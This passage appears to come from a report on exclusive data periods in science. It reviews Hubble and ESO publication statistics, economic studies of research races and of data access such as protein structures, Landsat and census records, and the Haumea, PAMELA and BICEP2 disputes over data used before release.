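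The median had been falling slowly before 2017 and kept falling at about the same pace, so Shaw and colleagues saw no discernible effect of the cut. They suggest that journals had become more efficient and that astronomers had got to know Hubble's data better.

The most recent cycles are hard to judge because slow teams have not had time to publish. Suppose each cycle has ten programmes, which produce their first papers after 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, a median of two years. Two and a half years after a cycle's observations, only the first six have published, and their median is 1.5 years. This effect, which statisticians call truncation, makes teams in the latest cycle seem faster even though nothing has changed.

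The list of Hubble papers ran to the end of 2024, and observations for Cycle 29 had mostly finished by the middle of 2022, so a Cycle 29 team that took three years to publish would be missing. To reduce this problem, Shaw and colleagues left out Cycle 30 and later cycles, along with any first paper that took eight years or more. They still call the 80% figure for Cycles 25 to 29 unreliable. The missing papers probably also lower the median time to publication for those cycles, which would make the cut in the proprietary period look more effective than it was. Shaw and colleagues still saw no clear effect, so a large one is less likely.

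*Chandra Publication Statistics* (2011) recommends counting only observations older than three or four times the median delay when calculating a related measure, the share of data that has led to a paper. For Hubble, that would mean waiting roughly five to eight years, so a fair comparison that includes the last of these cycles won't be possible until sometime between 2027 and 2030.

More time will not solve every problem with a before-and-after comparison. Other things changed along with the rule, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which fell in the middle of the later cycles and may have slowed some teams. The measure is also imprecise because it includes the months a paper spends with referees and the journal, though authors often post their work online several weeks before publication. It starts at a programme's last observation, when the earliest data may already be public. Some of the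 programmes had no proprietary period, so the cut could not have affected them.

Those programmes could serve as a control group. If teams that lost six months of exclusive access published sooner after 2017, and teams that never had any did not, the cut would be the likely cause. But the published medians group programmes only by date, so they don't allow this comparison.

### Other comparisons of speed

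In their 2015 plan for the telescope now called Roman, Spergel and colleagues reported "no strong correlation" between the length of proprietary periods and how promptly teams published. They inferred that losing exclusive access does not push teams to publish. They also noted that many teams with large programmes had given up their proprietary period, and concluded that these teams valued time to prepare before the observations more than exclusive access afterwards.

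The plan gives no data or method for the finding, which appears in an argument for releasing all of Roman's data immediately. The correlation might well be weak even if proprietary periods did affect how soon teams publish. Programmes without a proprietary period tend to be very large, and their teams often wait until they have years of observations before publishing. That delay could mask any tendency for open data to make teams publish sooner.

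A count from XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, seems to point the other way. Teams with urgent observations had six months of exclusive access, and their first papers most often appeared after about a year, compared with about two years for ordinary programmes. *XMM-Newton Publication Statistics* (2013) attributes the difference to the shorter exclusive period. But urgent observations cover events that many astronomers are watching at once, such as a stellar outburst, and teams would hurry to publish those under any rule.

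Spitzer's publication record is poor evidence that open data reduces publication, because the telescope's instruments, budget and programmes changed at the same time as its share of open data. In May 2009 it ran out of the liquid helium that cooled its instruments, and only part of one camera could continue working. The share of observing time with no proprietary period rose from 29% before then to 71% afterwards. The new observations led to far fewer papers, although the telescope spent more than twice as many hours observing. But the mission's budget had also fallen by more than two thirds, and it was running about 60 programmes in each cycle instead of 300. Many of these were long studies of planets, in which hundreds of hours might lead to a single paper.

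Scire and colleagues credit the lack of a proprietary period for the quick rise in papers early in Spitzer's mission. Spitzer's output levelled off after five years, compared with seven or eight for new telescopes on the ground. But the early teams were also unusually well funded, so it is hard to say how much open data contributed. The type of data also affected speed. Results from Spitzer's simplest camera came out about six months sooner than those from its other two instruments, as much time as Hubble's teams lost when their proprietary period was cut.

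### What the time to a first paper can show

In these records, a proprietary period of six or twelve months usually ends before the first paper appears. The median delay for Hubble teams is 1.6 to 2.1 years, so most publish after at least some of their data has become available to outsiders. To cover 80% of first papers, the period would have to last nearly four years.

Even so, the observing team usually publishes first. Shaw and colleagues found that outsiders tend to write the first paper only after more than five years. This suggests that outsiders rarely beat a team to its first paper, at least under Hubble's rules so far. The finding does not show what would happen without a proprietary period, or whether a team published a minor result first and then lost the main one to a rival.

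The time to first paper can even improve when a team is scooped. If a team would have published after two years, but an outsider uses its data to publish after one, the time falls by half even though the team has lost the credit. The measure also cannot show whether a student or a senior colleague got the credit within a team.

A paper's publication date is not a measure of its quality. The K2-18b team published very quickly, about three months after its June 2023 observation, but other groups later disputed its findings. If a shorter proprietary period made teams skip checks, they might publish their first papers sooner and produce more papers overall. Detecting the harm would require comparing how often later work corrected or contradicted papers written under different rules.

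Paper counts can show how long teams take to publish and whether others use the data afterwards. They cannot settle how long exclusive access should last, because that also depends on how much weight to give a team's credit and careful work against earlier access for everyone else.

### Programmes that never publish

Many observations never lead to a paper. *The ESO Survey of Non-Publishing Programmes* (Patat, Boffin and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,716 programmes that ESO scheduled between October 2006 and March 2013. By April 2016, 1,278 of them (47%) had no refereed paper from the team or from anyone else. ESO asked the principal investigators why, allowing them to give more than one reason, and received 965 replies.

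| Reason | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Still working on the data | 36.5% |
| Data not good enough | 20.9% |
| Other | 19.5% |
| No result, or an inconclusive one | 19.4% |
| Lack of resources | 18.2% |
| Not enough data | 17.1% |
| Had in fact published a refereed paper | 12.8% |
| Published, but without refereeing | 6.8% |
| Inadequate software from ESO | 6.3% |
| Question no longer interesting | 3.9% |

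The form had no separate option for being scooped. Some investigators wrote under "other" that another team had got results first, but a more common explanation there was that the project's leader had left astronomy. So scooping was probably not a leading cause, though investigators who called their questions "no longer interesting" may have meant something similar.

"Still working on the data" could be a polite excuse, so Patat and colleagues checked whether the number of such replies was plausible. Let *f* be the share of programmes that will ever produce a paper, and *C* the fraction of those that have already done so. The share of all programmes still to publish is then *f*(1 − *C*), and the share with no paper so far is 1 − *fC*. Among programmes with no paper, the fraction that will eventually have one is

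*R* = *f*(1 − *C*) / (1 − *fC*).

From the publication dates of 1,303 other papers, they estimated that *C* was 0.78. Of the respondents who had not already published, 39.6% said they were still working, and this share was used as *R*. The equation then gives *f* as about 0.75, which implies that 58.5% of the programmes should have had a paper by the time of the survey. The actual share, corrected for papers the observatory had missed, was 58.9%. The close match suggests that most of these investigators were telling the truth, and that about a quarter of the programmes will never produce a paper.

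Teams may take years to publish. Half of ESO's papers appear within three and a half years of the award of telescope time, and 95% within ten years. These delays include the wait for the observations, so they are not directly comparable with Hubble's.

The share of programmes that lead to a paper varies between observatories, again partly because they count differently. Shaw and colleagues found at least one paper for 88% of Hubble programmes up to Cycle 29. But one archival paper from 2023 used data from 1,652 programmes and was the first publication for some of them. ALMA's staff exclude papers that use a large fraction of all the observatory's calibration data. Stoehr and colleagues put ALMA's published share at about 70%, but in their table of all projects that received any data, including low-priority ones, 2,639 of 4,929 (54%) had publications.

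An unpublished programme is not always a failure. In *Closing the loop*, Stoehr, Muller and colleagues (2016) describe a similar survey at ALMA, which contacts investigators who have published nothing two years after their proprietary period ends. They stress that risky projects sometimes find nothing, and that an observatory that never had such results might be choosing its projects too cautiously. Still, an unpublished project takes up time that other astronomers could have used, and they estimate that running costs alone exceed €50,000 per paper at many observatories.

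Most of ESO's unpublished programmes remained unpublished after their data became public. The survey covered programmes scheduled at least three years earlier, so the usual twelve months of exclusive access had long since ended. Outsiders have little reason to use poor or incomplete data, and may not know that a team found nothing. A longer proprietary period would not improve bad observations. It would give more protection to teams that are still working or short of staff, but many of them would need several more years, during which nobody else could use the data.

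## Economic studies of scientific races and of data opened or closed

Economists have studied in other fields whether competition makes research teams hurry and whether hurrying makes their work worse, two questions that telescope publication records do not settle. They have modelled races between teams and measured the quality of what the teams produced. They have also tracked what happened to later research when data became easier or harder to get.

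### Why a rival makes a team hurry

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model a race between two researchers. Each has a breakthrough without the other knowing when, then decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. More time improves the work, but only the first to publish gets priority, so waiting longer raises the risk that the rival publishes first. If the two are equally able, the race has a single equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither researcher can do better by changing only their own.

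A simpler example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the quality of a result after *t* months of work is

*Q*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/6),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A rival may publish at any time, at a constant rate of *r* per month, and a team that comes second gets no credit. The chance that the rival has not yet published by month *t* is exp(−*rt*), so the team's expected credit is

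exp(−*rt*) × [1 − exp(−*t*/6)].

This is largest when the gain in quality from waiting a little longer exactly balances the added risk. That happens at

*t* = 6 ln(1 + 1/(6*r*)),

when the quality is 1/(1 + 6*r*).

If the team has a proprietary period, the rival cannot publish until it ends. The team can wait until then without any risk that the rival will publish first, but afterward the risk returns at its old rate. A team that would otherwise have published before the end of the period now does best to publish on the last day.

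| Rival's rate per month | Proprietary period | Best time to publish | Quality | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 5.9 months | 0.63 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 6 months | 0.63 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 12 months | 12 months | 0.86 | 100% |
| 0.3 | None | 2.7 months | 0.36 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 6 months | 6 months | 0.63 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 12 months | 12 months | 0.86 | 100% |

Against the faster rival, six months of protection raises quality from 0.36 to 0.63. Against the slower one, it guarantees the team credit but makes almost no difference to quality, because the team would have taken 5.9 months anyway. In this example, exclusive access improves the work only if it lasts longer than the team would otherwise have waited. A team that would take two years regardless would publish at the same time with six months of protection or twelve. This may partly explain why Hubble's shorter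 period had no clear effect on how soon teams published.

The improvement comes with a delay, since other scientists must wait twelve months for a result they would otherwise have had in under three. The example also depends on the rival needing the team's data, because a proprietary period does not stop a rival who has collected separate data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, add an earlier stage to the model, in which researchers decide how much to invest in getting a project started. A team that then works on the project for *m* months can expect it to be worth

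exp(−*dm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*W* + (1 − π)*L*].

Here *d* is the rate at which delay reduces the project's value, *P* is its potential (roughly, how important the answer would be) and *Q* is the quality of the work. The chance of finishing first is π, and *W* and *L* are the shares of the value that go to the first and second teams. The team chooses the *m* that maximizes the expression. Because *P* multiplies everything else, it does not affect that choice directly. It has an indirect effect because both teams invest more in an important question, which makes each more likely to have a rival. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the questions they consider most important.

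### Races to solve protein structures

Hill and Stein tested this prediction in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most projects have the same aim and use the same method. Scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971.

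The data bank calculates or checks several measures of quality itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these into an index. The first measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. The second measures how well the model fits the tenth of the data that scientists set aside for testing. The third counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

The sample consists of 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the data bank. To estimate a protein's potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

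About 6% of the low-potential proteins were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among the high-potential ones. Teams finished work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, but that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The timing estimate is less certain than the quality estimate because the records start when a team takes its X-ray measurements, so they leave out any months spent growing the crystal.

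Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, so the difference does not seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The same investigators also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their others, which suggests the cause is not just careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins.

Structural-genomics groups provide a stronger test. These publicly funded teams are meant to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to race. Quality fell with potential in these groups too, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference in slopes to competition, which they estimate lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this figure conservative because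 the structural-genomics groups may care a little about priority. The comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both kinds of group, but the structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins.

These groups also deposited their structures sooner, on average about seven months after taking the X-ray measurements, compared with about 20 months for other teams. This is partly because they usually had no paper to write. Still, their record suggests that scientists can release data quickly and do careful work when their careers depend less on being first.

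Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Those who thought it very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the only part of the study that randomly assigned competition, but it measures what researchers said they would do rather than what they did.

The loss of quality can matter in practice because drug designers need a fairly precise structure, and about 35% of those from ordinary laboratories missed a commonly cited threshold for the detail of the X-ray data. Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality, but improving a structure nearly always means doing a new experiment, at about $120,000 each, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971 on improving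 structures that others had rushed. Allowing for more uncertainty about the cost of an experiment widens the range to $1.5–8.8 billion.

This is good evidence for one part of Wright's argument about JWST, that fear of being scooped leads to hasty work, but weaker evidence about the effect of opening an archive. Rival structural biologists grow their own crystals and collect their own data, often without knowing about each other, whereas astronomers using an open archive would all have the same files from the same day. That might make races more common than in structural biology, or less damaging, since checking a hasty result would require no new observation.

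### What the losing team loses

In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein measured what scientists lose by coming second. The data bank keeps a deposited structure hidden until about the time its paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, they must have finished their work independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

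The scooped team was only 2.6% less likely to publish its paper, but nearly 20% less likely to get it into one of the top ten journals. Its paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of that gap came from appearing in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was about 4%.

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper, and compared their answers with the data bank's records. The scientists expected much worse outcomes than the records showed.

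| | Scientists' estimate | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine. In the invented example above, the losing team got nothing. If it instead kept 79% of the winner's credit, as these citation counts suggest, it would gain more from each extra month of work than it lost to the risk of being scooped, even against the faster rival. It would then have no reason to hurry. The same is true with the 59% penalty that scientists expect, so the loss of citations to a single paper probably does not fully explain their haste.

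Longer-term damage may explain more of it. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, with a loss of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Losers were also about 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later. Reputation affected how credit was divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got 46%.

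The main threat to these estimates is that better teams may win more often, and their papers would have earned more citations anyway. Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict, with low-ranked teams sometimes beating high-ranked ones. A more serious limit is that the main results cover teams scooped in the last few months, when they had already finished. Teams scooped earlier took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work, and often added more structures or more analysis of the protein's function.

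A protein structure also has one right answer, which leaves the second team little new to report. In astronomy, teams may reach different conclusions from the same observation, as they did with K2-18b, so a second paper may be as valuable as the first.

Structural biology has since changed. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures that AlphaFold, an AI system, had predicted without new experiments (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The racing studies use data from before then, so the rewards for being first may be different now.

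### Genes and satellite images

The protein studies are about the teams that produce data. To learn what everyone else loses from exclusive access, economists have looked for cases where such access began or ended for some data but not for others.

Around 2000, a public project and a private company, Celera, were both trying to sequence the human genome. Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first. Each gene became free to use once the public project sequenced it again, which took at most two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, and found 20 to 30% less subsequent scientific research and product development, such as the creation of genetic tests, on Celera's genes.

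Celera's rights lasted about as long as the longer proprietary periods at observatories, but their effects persisted after they ended. A short delay may therefore hold back later work for longer than the delay itself, possibly because researchers who had started on the public genes kept building on what they knew. The main weakness of this conclusion is that the two sets of genes may have differed from the beginning. If the public project had reached the most promising genes first, Celera's genes would have attracted less work whatever terms the company set.

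Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences named in patent applications with later research and investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would be misleading.

Sampat and Williams therefore compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones. They also used differences between patent examiners. *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation* (Ouellette, 2015) describes this second approach. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so two similar genes may end up with different protection because different examiners handled the applications. The method fails if lenient examiners tend to receive applications for more valuable genes. With both approaches, Sampat and Williams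 found that patents had on average no important effect on follow-on work.

Both results can be right. A patent restricts how others use an invention, but the application describes it publicly. Celera restricted the use of its data by contract, and a researcher who wanted to build on them had to deal with the company first. This may explain why the results differ, though neither study tests the explanation directly. If so, control over access to data harms later research more than a legal claim over their commercial use does.

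Landsat, a series of NASA satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972, is an example of access improving for everyone. From 1985 to 1995 the programme was privately run, an image cost $4,400, and buyers could not share it. When the US government took the programme back, it cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. The images for a typical study, which compared three places at two dates each, had cost $26,400 and now cost $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

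Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. They divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good images by 1985 with blocks that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Easier access after 1995 should have made more difference where there were more images to use. They needed this comparison because science was growing anyway, so a count of papers before and after 1995 would not have isolated the effect of access.

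After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered blocks rose about threefold relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers about sixfold. Each block averaged only 0.15 papers a year. The main threat to this result is that well-covered places might have become more popular for some other reason, such as rapid growth in Chinese science or the arrival of new images. The result held when Nagaraj and colleagues left out China and accounted for new images, and the number of Landsat papers also grew faster than the number of other papers in earth and environmental science. But the price and the sharing rule changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

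Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Papers by newcomers, meaning those with no author who had used Landsat during the commercial years, covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers by established users. The newcomers tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, the average distance between the authors and a newly studied place was 3,196 kilometres, and Nagaraj and colleagues estimated that it would have been 5,799 if established users had done the same studies. These findings about who took part are less secure than the threefold rise, because they describe trends without the comparison between blocks.

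Landsat images still cost a significant amount after 1995. The government put them online for free in 2008, and downloads then rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

### Vetted access to census records

Some data are too sensitive to release to everyone, however long the wait. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual people and businesses, and outside researchers can apply to use them. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) describe the process in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* A researcher first submits a proposal, which officials judge on its merits, feasibility, disclosure risk and benefit to the bureau. The researcher must then pass a security check and take an oath of confidentiality, and faces the same penalties as a bureau employee for breaking it.

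Even then, the records stay on the bureau's own servers, and staff review every result before releasing it. Until the bureau began to allow some remote use in 2019, researchers had to do all their work in a secure room with cameras and a bureau employee on site.

At first, researchers had to travel to the bureau's headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, a network of 31 secure centres opened across the country, many at universities. Nagaraj and Tranchero used these openings to study how easier access affected 10,060 economists who worked mainly with data. They compared those whose university gained a centre with similar economists who had none nearby, before and after each opening.

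A local centre more than doubled the use of the confidential records, though only from about 0.005 papers per economist per year to about 0.011. Economists with a local centre also published 18% more papers in leading journals, and policy documents cited more of their work.

The gain in leading journals was about 0.023 papers a year, roughly four times the increase in papers that used the records. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the records, the gain shrank by only about a quarter. They conclude that economists learned new topics and methods from colleagues who worked at the centre. As support, they found gains only among economists who cited research done at the centre or whose colleagues did such research.

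A large indirect effect would also appear if universities that won a centre were improving for other reasons. This is the main threat to the study, and Nagaraj and Tranchero tested it in several ways. Publication rates were not rising faster at these universities before the centres opened. Theoretical economists, who have no use for the records, did not benefit. Administrators said in interviews that the choice of sites depended partly on geography, and Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had a centre nearby. The results also held for economists at other universities in the same city, who were less likely to have helped bring the centre there. Some other change could still have helped economists who work with data when the centres opened, but these tests make that less likely.

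The distance to a secure room changed for these economists, but the proposal, the security check and the review of results stayed in place. The study therefore shows that vetted access can produce valuable research, but not how much research the vetting prevents.

Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) found in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that only 589 of 91,570 economics papers published between 1991 and 2019 had used the bureau's confidential data. Those papers were 50% more likely to appear in one of the five leading journals than other papers by the same authors. But 59% of them had an author who had already published in such a journal, compared with 38% of other papers. One administrator said an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. Running the network costs over $7 million a year, before rent, so adding centres is an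 expensive way to widen access.

### Careful work and wider use

The protein studies suggest that competition makes work worse, while the Landsat and census studies found that wider access led to more highly cited papers and more papers in leading journals. These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Hill and Stein measured how well scientists carried out a project, whereas citations and journal rankings measure how much attention a paper received, which may have little to do with its accuracy. Hill and Stein note that in structural biology, structures in the most prominent general journals tend to be of lower quality than those in specialist ones. The Landsat and census studies did not count errors, so wider access may have produced both more influential research and more hasty research.

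The evidence on fairness is also mixed. Charging high prices for data or keeping it in secure rooms favoured established scientists at wealthy institutions. But when scientists raced, losing hurt novices most, and obscure laboratories got less credit even when they won.

An exclusive period can prevent a rush and the wasteful repeat experiments that follow, but it can also delay work that nobody else is doing. As in the JWST dispute, which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders would ask the same question as the original team, which the data holder can seldom know in advance. Newcomers to Landsat research, for example, brought topics that included the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails.

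## Case reports: leaks, disputes over credit, errors and discoveries by outsiders

Publication counts and economic studies average over thousands of projects, so they don't show how withheld data get out or what people then do with them. Individual cases do, and they also help to separate misuse, error and rediscovery, which are easy to confuse in arguments about early access. Misuse means taking data without the owners' permission or without giving them credit. An error is a false conclusion, which a team can reach just as easily from its own data. Rediscovery means finding something in data that other people collected, whether or not they had noticed it themselves. Misuse and rediscovery can be hard to tell apart, as astronomers learned in 2005.

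### Haumea and the telescope logs

In December 2004, Michael Brown's team at Caltech found a bright, icy object beyond Neptune, now known as the dwarf planet Haumea. The team planned to announce it at a conference the following September, after studying it with the Spitzer telescope. Brown later wrote, in a statement quoted in Universe Today's *10th Planet Controversy*, that they had taken a chance that nobody else would find it in the meantime.

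On 20 July 2005, the conference organisers put summaries of the talks online. Three of the summaries used the team's code name for the object, K40506A, and suggested that it was brighter, and perhaps larger, than any other known object in its region. The same code name appeared in a Chilean telescope's observing records, which anyone could open on the web. In Caltech's *The electronic trail of the discovery of 2003 EL61*, Brown used the web server's logs to reconstruct what happened next. 2003 EL61 was Haumea's provisional name.

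| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July, 8:08 to 8:26 | Someone at the Institute of Astrophysics of Andalusia, in Spain, opens several of the observing records, the first through a search engine and others apparently by guessing their addresses |
| 27 July, 23:13 | Pablo Santos-Sanz of the institute emails a discovery report to the Minor Planet Center, which registers such finds, from the same computer. It contains positions from three nights in 2003 |
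| 28 July, 8:56 to 8:58 | Someone at a second computer in the institute opens the records again, including several new nights |
| 28 July, 20:17 to 20:35 | Observers in Mallorca look at the object at the request of José Luis Ortiz, who leads the Spanish team |
| 28 July, 21:42 | Ortiz emails a second report, with the new observations and many archival ones, from the second computer |
| 29 July, 2:07 | Brown emails Ortiz to congratulate him |

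The object moves across the sky, so its position on a single night would have been of little use. Brown pointed out that with positions from several nights, any astronomer could work out where it had been and where it would go. Neither Spanish report mentioned the records.

According to the Spanish team, Santos-Sanz had already found the object in the team's own images from March 2003. The team then saw the conference summary, searched for the code name to check whether the two objects were the same, and found too little in the records to tell. *Searching Google for Unpublished Data* (Schneier on Security, 2005) reports that Ortiz admitted reading the records but told New Scientist that this was "perfectly legitimate" because Google had led him to a public website. *One Find, Two Astronomers* (Overbye, 2005) describes an email in which Ortiz told Brown that Brown's habit of "hiding objects"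 had harmed science, and that none of this would have happened if Brown had reported the find.

Brown wrote that he could not tell what the Spanish astronomers had known or how they had used the records, but that they should have acknowledged the records regardless. He later wondered why they had found the object in 28-month-old images only in the week his summary appeared. He asked the International Astronomical Union (IAU) to take away their status as discoverers and condemn their conduct.

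The server logs prove that someone at the institute read the records before both reports, but the timings are consistent with Santos-Sanz having found the object either before or after that. The team did not disclose that the records had been read, and it owed Brown an acknowledgement even if it had used them only as a check. Ortiz's argument about secrecy was stronger, because credit for such an object normally goes to whoever first reports enough positions to calculate an orbit, and Brown had chosen not to report any.

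The IAU had no procedure for such a dispute. In September 2008, it accepted the name Haumea, which the Caltech team had proposed. Its announcement listed the date and place of discovery as those of the Spanish images and left the discoverer's name blank.

On 29 July 2005, Brown's team learned that outsiders could find its data on another object, Eris, in the same way, so it announced Eris that day, earlier than planned.

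The Chilean records were only a log of where the telescope had pointed, without images. Publishing the coordinates of a planet like K2-18b reveals little because astronomers already know where it is, but the coordinates of a newly found moving object are most of the discovery. That is a good reason for a rule like Keck's, which protects the descriptions of observations as well as the measurements. Astronomers had long protected such information in other ways. Overbye writes that in 1930 the Lowell Observatory withheld details of Pluto's position so that its own staff could be first to calculate the orbit, and that some observers used to write false coordinates in their logbooks.

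### PAMELA and the photographed slide

PAMELA was a satellite experiment that measured antimatter in cosmic rays. By the summer of 2008, its team had found more high-energy positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, than standard theory predicted. Dark matter particles destroying one another could produce such an excess, but so could a nearby pulsar, a kind of collapsed star.

The team planned to submit the result to Nature, which restricts what authors may publicise before publication. Team members therefore showed the data only briefly in their talks and did not hand them out. Symmetry's *Paparazzi or preprints?* (2008) describes such brief showings at summer conferences as common in the field.

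On 20 August, audience members at a conference in Stockholm photographed the slide. At least two groups read the data points off photographs and used them in papers posted online the same month, according to Physics Today's *Physicists aflutter about data photographed at conference* (2008). In one of these papers, *Minimal Dark Matter predictions and the PAMELA positron excess*, Cirelli and Strumia (2008) compared the points with their own theory, in which dark matter consists of a single kind of particle about 10,000 times as heavy as a proton. They found a good match if conditions in the galaxy strengthened the signal by a factor of between 3 and 100.

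Cirelli and Strumia named the speaker and said that the data points came from a photograph. They also warned that they could only estimate the uncertainties, so a close fit was encouraging but not a reliable measure of how well the theory worked.

Physicists disagreed about whether anyone had behaved badly. *Should cameras be banned at conference presentations?* (Cartwright 2008) quotes PAMELA's principal investigator, Piergiorgio Picozza: "It happened. We learnt. This is life!" The cosmologist Andrew Jaffe thought it fair to write that PAMELA had hinted at an excess, but called photographing the slides "amateur spycraft". Dark and Otherwise (2008), a physics blog, reported that the physicists who used the data in one paper had asked the speaker for permission. If so, the word "stolen" hardly fits, though one speaker may not have been entitled to consent for the whole collaboration.

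In October, the PAMELA team posted its own paper. Mirko Boezio, who had given the Stockholm talk, explained in Physics World's *PAMELA bares all* that others were already using the preliminary data, so the team needed a reference that credited the whole collaboration. He added that Nature lets authors post papers online before publication. Under that policy, the team could have shared its results as soon as the analysis was ready.

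The official data confirmed the photographed points and added one at higher energy. Their meaning was much less certain. Protons have the same charge as positrons and are about a thousand times as common, so the instrument had to reject nearly all of them. The team estimated from its tests that one proton in 100,000 would pass as a positron, or about one false positron for every hundred real ones. A rate ten times higher would have meant one for every ten. Stéphane Coutu, who had worked on a rival experiment, told Physics World that weaker rejection than the team believed could produce exactly the rise it saw. Nobody could have checked the rejection rate from a photograph. The eventual Nature paper was more cautious about dark matter than the early speculation and named pulsars as a plausible alternative, according to CERN Courier.

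The affair does not seem to have changed conference rules much. At a physics meeting in 2010, Johnston found one sign forbidding photography and suspected it was left over from the previous week's event (Johnston, *Have they banned the 'physics paparazzi'?*, 2010).

### BICEP2 and the borrowed dust map

In 2014, another team, working with the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole, took data from a conference slide, with worse results. BICEP2 studied the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant. That expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a swirling pattern in the radiation's polarization (the direction in which its waves vibrate).

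In March 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that it had found such a pattern. The strength of the waves is measured by a number called *r*, which is zero if there are none. Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) estimated *r* at about 0.20 in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, before allowing for other sources of the pattern.

Dust in our galaxy can produce a similar pattern. BICEP2 measured only one frequency, so it could not separate the two sources by colour. The European satellite Planck observed at nine frequencies and had the data to map the polarised dust, but had not yet released that map. The BICEP2 team had chosen a patch of sky with little dust and estimated the remaining contamination from six models. For one of these, the team digitised maps from an April 2013 talk by Planck scientists.

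*Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the Bicep2 Region* (Flauger, Hill and Spergel, 2014) explained why the maps were misleading. The important quantity was the polarization fraction *p*, the polarized light from dust divided by all the light from dust. The Planck scientists had not intended the version on the slide for calculations. It probably still included the infrared glow of distant galaxies, which is unpolarized and so made the fraction too low. If a patch of dust gives off 10 units of light, 1 of them polarized, the true fraction is 10%. Adding 10 units of unpolarized background makes it appear to be 5%.

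The error grows in the next step, because the contamination depends on the square of *p*. For one of their dust models, Ade and colleagues give the approximate relation

*r* ≈ 0.20 − 13*p*².

With *p* at 5%, as the team assumed, *r* is still about 0.17. At 10% it falls to 0.07, and at a little over 12% gravitational waves are not needed to explain any of the signal. The slide influenced more than the one model that used it. Flauger and colleagues noted that the other models used average fractions close to the slide's, and would all need rescaling if that figure was wrong.

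The BICEP2 team had put its main measurements online, so outsiders could test the claim quickly. Flauger and colleagues posted their analysis in May, about two months after the announcement. They found that a model with dust and no gravitational waves fitted BICEP2's measurements about as well as the team's explanation did. Their estimates of the dust were uncertain by a factor of about three, so dust could account for the whole signal or leave room for gravitational waves. They also used digitised Planck slides, but only as a final check on three other methods.

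*Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) points out that the slide-based model was in the first version of the BICEP2 paper but not in the version published in a journal in June. In the June version, the team conceded that public data could not rule out enough dust to explain the entire signal, and added in a note at the end that the dust might well be brighter than in any of its models. Scientists from BICEP2 and Planck then combined their data and concluded that the signal came from dust, according to *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* (2017). They also learned that polarized dust emission is not always weakest where there is least dust, which undercut the original reason for choosing that patch of sky.

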